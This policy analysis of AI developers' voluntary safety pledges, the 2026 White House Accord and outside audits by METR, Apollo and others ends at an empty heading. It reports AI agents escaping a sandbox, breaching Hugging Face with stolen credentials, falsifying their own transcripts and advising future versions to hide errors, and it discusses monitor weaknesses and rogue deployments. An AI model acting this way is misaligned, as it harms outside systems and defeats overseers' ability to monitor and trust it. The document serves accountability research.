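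The signatories accepted a stricter duty on their own conduct. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below thresholds of intolerable risk set in advance. But each company would set its own thresholds, with outside input, and judge for itself whether a model had crossed them. It could also change its approach later if it explained the change publicly.

Each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined after Seoul. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks published by December 2025, ten of them from the original 16 signatories. The other six original signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, were missing from the list ten months after the deadline.

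The frameworks that did appear differ a good deal on outside checks. The table below draws on the passages about accountability that METR quotes.

| Company | Outside check | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A third-party review, about once a year, of whether it followed its own policy | Covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" |
| OpenAI | Independent evaluation of dangerous capabilities; outside stress tests of safeguards | Only if OpenAI decides a release warrants it and suitable testers are available |
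| Google DeepMind | Sharing information with governments and possibly other organisations | The company aims to tell governments about a serious unmitigated risk, and "may" tell others |
| Meta | External experts can take part in risk assessment | "Where appropriate" |
| Microsoft | None; internal audit and board oversight | The auditors belong to the company |

Of these promises, only Anthropic's had a timetable. Its reviewer would still have checked only whether the company followed its steps, not whether those steps made its models safe.

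When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The racing models would predict this of a firm that expects its rivals to keep developing. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, which at least give outsiders an argument to examine, as METR did with the company's claim about automated research.

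### What preceded the pledges of September 2026

The next round of promises followed a security breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to get into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, later investigated. OpenAI had not known what its own models were doing, so even a sincere statement from the company that week about their behaviour could easily have been false.

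Meta also reported in August that a model had reached beyond its test environment. By 10 September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into outside systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

On 28 July, between the breach and most of these disclosures, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition on slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Experts told Nolan that the developers want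 neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules. If so, the developers want checks partly so that they can trust one another.

Early in September, NDTV reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had quit, warning that AI could kill all humans. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, and he committed Anthropic unilaterally to the first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and that OpenAI would match the commitment. This went much further than the 2023 promise to draw on outside experts, although each company still had to negotiate contracts with particular evaluators.

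Both companies also had to consider investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's share listing. The prospectus included a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time.

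The federal government also put pressure on developers, though erratically. In early June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a bipartisan draft of a federal AI law, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The same week, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. He had revoked President Biden's AI order 17 months earlier (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). His administration also made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. A developer subject to them might well prefer an auditor it chose itself.

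The companies have acknowledged only some of these links. OpenAI said that after the breach it deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. That links the breach to OpenAI's internal controls but not to outside checks. Altman linked the delayed listing to safety. Nolan links the employees' statement to the breach, but the statement was mainly about AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic had raised that concern in June, before the breach. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Nolan that many people probably felt a general unease with many causes.

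The rest is inference from timing. Coxon left days before Amodei's essay appeared, but that doesn't show that one led to the other. A company about to sell shares would clearly benefit from an outsider's assurance, and one facing new laws may hope to pre-empt them, but OpenAI was also publicly proposing federal rules. These pressures all fell within the same three months, so dates alone are not enough to separate their effects.

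### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's new official term for AI) with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its central passage, in which each company commits to four layers of controls and audits:

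1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. A duty to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
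4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking closely matches the summer's incidents and is very likely connected to them, but the signatories gave a different reason for the Accord as a whole, writing that the layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the same point at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The New York Times reported that day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report came too late to have prompted the Accord, but it illustrates why a company's internal team may not be enough.

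The third layer is firmer than the earlier joint promises because it doesn't include the phrase "as appropriate" or make an exception for cases where testers are hard to find. Its weakness is that the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor checks only whether they do it, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed would pass.

The signatories also settled little about how the audits will work. Business Standard notes that the Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the company has no duty to publish the findings. A company faces no penalty for ignoring the auditor or never hiring one. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories,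 however, wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

Two months later, on 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates, CNA (2026) reported. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have had its board committee meet to review compliance. An auditor may therefore start work a month before the company must have any standards to audit against. The published milestones include no deadline for completing an audit.

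Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen evaluators to work inside their companies before the December meeting. Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI business had signed the Accord, attended the meeting and accepted its dates. (The Accord named xAI, but the White House listed SpaceX among the participants. Musk runs both.) Google and Meta had gone further early in 2026, before the Accord existed, by giving METR access to their internal models. xAI and Nvidia did not take part, though both have published safety frameworks.

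Nvidia fits the Accord awkwardly because, although it trains some models, it mainly sells the chips that other developers use. The Accord places the same duties on companies with very different businesses, which Wang and colleagues had criticised in the 2023 commitments.

### The argument over voluntary promises

The best argument for voluntary promises is that they can prepare the way for laws. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and one company piloted the idea that September. Sixteen companies agreed to adopt such frameworks the following May, and by the end of 2025 California had a law requiring large developers to publish and follow them. Legislators could copy a practice companies had already tried. Some supporters of the 2023 commitments had hoped for this. A White House official called the commitments a "bridge to regulation", and Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration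 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

Promises can also outlast a government. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but nobody withdrew the commitments that the companies had made to Biden. A joint promise may ease the trust dilemma between developers, because each can expect its rivals to hire auditors by the same date.

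In June 2024, less than two weeks after the Seoul summit, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight and hold a great deal of non-public information about the risks of their systems (Computer Weekly, *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, 2024). "We do not think they can all be relied upon to share it voluntarily," they wrote. In February, the British government, which later announced the Seoul commitments jointly with South Korea, had written that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems.

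OpenAI replied that safe and reliable systems are critical to its business, and that 92% of the Fortune 500 would not be using its tools if they were not safe or capable. Such wide use is reasonable evidence that the tools work well enough for office tasks, but it provides little evidence about rare catastrophic risks.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The wording of most of these promises makes that hard to rule out. A company that has promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" can hardly break that promise, so the absence of proven breaches between 2023 and 2026 is weak evidence in the companies' favour.

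On balance, the record supports using voluntary promises as a step towards law much more than using them as a substitute for it. The Accord's deadlines are an improvement because anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor by 31 December. But a company can still rewrite a promise it finds too burdensome, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause.

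## Outside checks that have been carried out, and on what terms

Four of the six companies that signed the Accord had already let outsiders examine their unreleased models. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had also opened their risk arguments or internal monitoring to outside criticism. The reports from these checks are better evidence of what developers will accept than their promises, because most describe what the evaluators saw and what the company could cut from the report. METR took part in nearly all the deeper checks, so the record also reflects the terms METR was willing to accept.

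### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for excessive agreement with users, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and the ability to undermine human oversight. Neither company asked the other to confirm a particular safety claim, so the exercise was closer to evaluation than to verification.

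Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other little more access than a customer gets. Each used the other's public API, with some of the external safety filters relaxed. Anthropic could not run tests that require access to a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because its own tools did not work well with that model.

Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated crimes. The praise for o3 is somewhat credible because a competitor has little reason to flatter. The scores are less credible because a Claude model did the judging and the results depended on what Bowman and colleagues call a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

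The companies exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August. In its report, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-5 was much less prone to excessive agreement. It had launched GPT-5 only weeks after the tests, so the tests probably had little to do with the improvement.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Later in 2025, Anthropic asked METR to check its written argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for duties that the company's own policy might later impose.

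METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the materials Anthropic gave METR to read: the full report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample test data, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not reached a more dangerous level of autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its conclusions would depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. In follow-up questions, METR asked how Anthropic had tested its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls, and METR could not publish the answers to the checklist.

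OpenAI had filled in a similar checklist for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that its test results were not misleading. A checklist still relies on the company's honesty, but a false written answer is harder to explain later than a failure to raise the subject.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to cut from its own report. These covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its generations of models differ, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR, which had seen the passages, found the cuts small and justified, and confirmed that the public version marked each one.

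METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic also changed the report in response to METR's criticisms. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Someone who read only the final review would see a better argument than the one Anthropic first submitted.

In 2026, METR published two reviews of each of Anthropic's reports, one of the original argument and one of the version Anthropic planned to publish. It recommended reading the first review. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A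 pre-release reviewer would not have had that evidence.

The May 2026 review of the claim about automated research went further. Besides the weak reasoning, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" in the original version. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of any public report of the model automating a major field of research. Someone told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the main finding, which concerned the weakness of Anthropic's own case.

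All three reviews covered models that customers were already using, so no release depended on them. Their documented effects were corrections to Anthropic's reports. METR reviewed two sections of the company's next risk report in October and November 2026, so the practice has at least become regular.

### Four companies' internal models

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR investigated its own question rather than checking a developer's claim. It asked whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) could start a "rogue deployment" inside a developer, meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents plausibly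 had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small edits in response.

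METR let any company leave without public notice at any point before approving the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have left, so readers of the public report cannot tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. In the disclosure models, the option to leave unannounced makes a check more attractive to a developer that is unsure of its own safety.

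METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capability. In those models, a safe developer accepts a check because the result sets it apart from its rivals. Here, a company could earn credit for taking part but hardly any for having the best safeguards, so the report put little pressure on companies that stayed out.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers, and that this influenced both the exit option and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment.

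### The Hugging Face investigation

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. The two organisations sent three people, who reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They planned to stay for two days but spent six there over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

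OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the agents' earlier misconduct in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of the company's safeguards, investigation and repairs.

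The day before the agreement, METR had published its view of what outsiders should investigate after such an incident. The OpenAI investigation left out three of those topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Anyone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would probably most want answers to these questions.

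OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and some of the messages the agents had left for one another on an unauthorised message board. The evaluators asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on their last planned day, a file of about 1.2 million message-board entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, they said they could not draw confident conclusions. Two days later they proposed that OpenAI collect a much broader set of records, but offered to go ahead without it if the report made the gaps clear. OpenAI said collecting the records would take substantial extra time and chose to go ahead without them. It also invited the evaluators back to ask questions about the data they already had.

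On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the evaluators tested how much was missing. They took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the evaluators found the transcripts for only three of those. OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test on a larger sample, which suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

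OpenAI then gathered a fuller set of transcripts and invited the evaluators back for 15 and 16 August. This time it supplied 1,196, selected with a simple search whose terms the evaluators knew. The evaluators repeated the test with 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more.

Comparing the message board with the transcripts partly addresses the completeness problem, because they were separate records of the same events and each could reveal gaps in the other. The comparison could not reveal anything missing from both, such as plans that agents exchanged elsewhere and carried out in runs whose transcripts nobody supplied. The agents had also gained control of the system that held the board before OpenAI copied the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

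The extra visits changed the findings. The evaluators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they eventually found at least 96 cases. If the work had ended after two days, the public report would have left this out. The Decoder had earlier reported that the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, but METR and Redwood concluded in the final report that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

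The evaluators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search the company's systems or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the evaluators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They noticed no deliberate deception by this model but were not confident they would have caught it. METR accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation.

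OpenAI agreed at the outset that the evaluators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. The private report had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the evaluators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed the public version's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving OpenAI's comments.

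The evaluators wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They said this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Readers cannot measure the effect because there is no franker version to compare. But evaluators who worry about future invitations are more likely to soften a criticism than to invent one, so the criticisms in the report are probably more reliable than the absence of criticism elsewhere in it.

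METR and OpenAI published separate reports on 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the evaluators' was 91. OpenAI wrote in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the outside assessment had informed its own analysis. The evaluators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so their work cannot be taken as confirming what OpenAI wrote about its safeguards and repairs.

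Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems without permission. METR's online list of updates, which runs to 5 November 2026, includes no investigation of those incidents. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Hugging Face report, so a review may exist or be under way, but no findings from one have come to light.

### Tests of internal monitoring

Developers use monitoring systems to watch what AI agents do inside the company. An evaluator has to know how these systems work to learn whether a determined agent could evade them, so this is one of the most sensitive kinds of access to grant.

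Anthropic was the first company to let a METR employee attack part of its monitoring and security systems. A member of Anthropic's staff had proposed the exercise, which lasted three weeks. The METR employee found several new weaknesses, which METR announced in March 2026.

OpenAI ran a similar pilot from 21 July to 11 August, overlapping with the first two Hugging Face visits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied on site by OpenAI employees and worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, at least one of which could have let agents take many actions unmonitored.

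OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. This is the clearest case so far of a company reporting that it changed its defences because of an embedded evaluation. The evaluators tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose any redactions on their own. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC story, reports the evaluators' explanation that the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. Publishing a detailed list of the system's weaknesses would help anyone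 trying to evade it, which is a good reason to keep the details secret. It is a much weaker reason to stop evaluators from saying whether OpenAI had removed something.

### Deeper access and thinner disclosure

The main METR checks compare as follows:

| Check | What evaluators saw | Company's control over what the public read | What readers could learn about cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Full report, internal critique, test data, answers from staff | Could redact its own report | Where each cut was, and METR's opinion of it |
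| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Could withhold its information or leave unannounced | Whether METR thought the cuts important |
| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Transcripts, agents' messages, researchers | Could redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Whether important cuts remained unexplained, and descriptions of some cuts |
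| OpenAI monitoring pilot, 2026 | Internal code, documents, some technical staff | Agreed to a broad summary only, and could redact it | Nothing without OpenAI's consent |

The pilot let evaluators see more of a company's defences than any other check, but the public learned the least from it. In the same weeks, OpenAI dealt with the same two organisations over the Hugging Face investigation and accepted much fuller publication. The difference probably comes from the subject, since distrust of the evaluators cannot explain it. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, and people already knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, so OpenAI had less left to hide and more to gain from a credible explanation. By contrast, almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about the weaknesses in its monitoring.

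Some conflict over redactions is hard to avoid. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a company's training method may be both a trade secret and the best explanation of why its model misbehaved. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

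### Testing by governments

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Three months later, the US institute and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested OpenAI's o1 in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described the o1 results as preliminary and partial, because they had measured only what the model could do in certain fields, and judging the risk would require evidence on other factors.

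The US institute also tried to extend testing to smaller developers. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported in February 2025 that Scale AI, a company that sells training data, would test models on the institute's behalf. Developers could choose whether to share the results with governments, which made testing easy to accept but let them keep bad results private.

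According to published accounts, developers have given government and private testers different kinds of evidence. Both groups have received models before release. METR, a private tester, has also obtained internal documents, interviews, transcripts of agents' work and a close look at monitoring systems. Government testers have examined models' capabilities and, in some cases, their safeguards, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.5.

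Developers may trust METR with more access, or they may worry that a government could act on what it learns. The institutes may also have asked for less, since testing a model requires less access than reviewing how a company monitors it. The published results don't show which explanation is right, because they cover what the testers did but not what they requested. Most of the evidence on the agreements dates from 2024 and early 2025, before CAISI replaced the US institute, so current terms may differ.

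### Who is missing

METR marks each risk assessment on its website according to whether the developer took part. The list runs to September 2026 and has 22 entries, and the developer took part in 19 of them. Eighteen of those 19 concern only OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta each appear once, in the Frontier Risk Report. METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and model use, but the list has no assessment of an xAI model. Nvidia does not appear on the list.

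The three assessments without company involvement all concern Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Their developers had published the model weights, so METR did not need permission to test them. Outsiders can learn a lot about a model's abilities this way, but almost nothing about how its developer monitors the systems it uses internally.

Every developer in the record agreed to be checked, so METR's repeated finding that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low is weak evidence about developers that never submitted a comparable argument. Even a willing developer can steer a check towards its stronger areas by limiting the dates or questions it covers. OpenAI set such limits after the breach, although the evaluators still reported plenty that was unflattering. A list of completed checks also cannot show how often developers refuse them.

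## The terms for evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside the company with much the same access as employees. The contracts each then negotiated are private, but the companies and the evaluators have described many of the terms. These terms are good evidence of what each company would concede when no law required it to, and of what evaluators would settle for.

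### The argument over publication

Amodei had said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had said assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time.

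By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

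OpenAI's reply is compatible with the sources' account. A company that never edits a report can still decide much of its content by defining "confidential" broadly enough, and it can also influence when the report appears. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time to fix findings before publication.

### What Anthropic conceded to METR

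On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* says the access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Otherwise, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions.

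Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, so an unreasonable redaction could draw public criticism. OpenAI's evaluators had no such right in the monitoring pilot they reported on a week later.

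Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review. An evaluator in the lowest tier therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which decides whether the evaluator moves up a tier.

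Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Banks cannot choose their examiners, but Anthropic chose METR.

### OpenAI's four agreements

A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR had worked with the company before. The other two are Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. METR's first task concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts.

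| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; provisionally, a second study of monitoring | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
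| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Systems seen | Close to what Anthropic's risk teams see | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals |
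| Staff and internal messages | Staff may talk as to a colleague; access to messages not reported | Staff whom OpenAI selects; no internal messaging | Staff access not reported; no internal messaging | Staff whom OpenAI approves; no internal messaging | Staff access not reported; no internal messaging |
| Payment | None, under METR's general policy | Not reported | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Not reported |
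| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Right to publish | Yes; may dispute redactions | Two reports; may explain how redactions affect them | Yes, after redaction | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Yes, but OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

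The two descriptions of what a company may redact differ greatly. OpenAI has the right to ask Transluce to redact "other non-public information" from its report, and almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also discloses a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers and that the released models did not, its public report could give only the results for the released models. The ban matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes.

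METR has more freedom than the others to choose its questions. Within the one training run, it sets its own priorities and designs its own searches and experiments. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

Goodfire's work fits the definition of independent verification least well, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

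### Apollo's terms

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the clearest attempt to base an embedded evaluation on safety claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

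The claims depend on one another. If a model can plan subversion without showing it in its chain of thought, a clean record of internal use proves little, because the people and programs reading it could have missed an attempt. If training rewarded subversion, a clean test result also deserves less trust. This is a current concern at OpenAI, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

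The second claim is weaker than the one Apollo Research originally thought a developer should be able to make. Apollo had asked for evidence suggesting that the model has no propensity for subversion, but the claim in the agreement covers only whether tests elicit subversion. A model with that propensity would still satisfy the claim if it recognised the tests and behaved well in them.

The limits on access also weaken the third claim. Apollo can examine only agreed models over agreed periods, so it could at most conclude that those models did not attempt subversion in those periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might be unfavourable.

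A similar rule lets OpenAI ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo found that one of the rewards used in training had taught a model to evade a monitor. OpenAI could call the reward's design a trade secret and ask Apollo to remove it. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain that readers could no longer check it. The rule depends on OpenAI's motive, which would be very hard to prove when the same detail is both embarrassing and commercially valuable. Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", is probably better protection.

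The rule on what employees say is stricter. Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement by the company. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or, failing that, ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

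This rule is defensible, since employees can be wrong and a company should not have to answer for every rumour. But a request for an attestation may reveal that somebody talked. Apollo can suggest names but may speak only to staff whom OpenAI selects, so the company might easily guess who it was. If any other employee approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee with a serious concern would have to accept the company knowing she had raised it.

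### The dismissals at OpenAI

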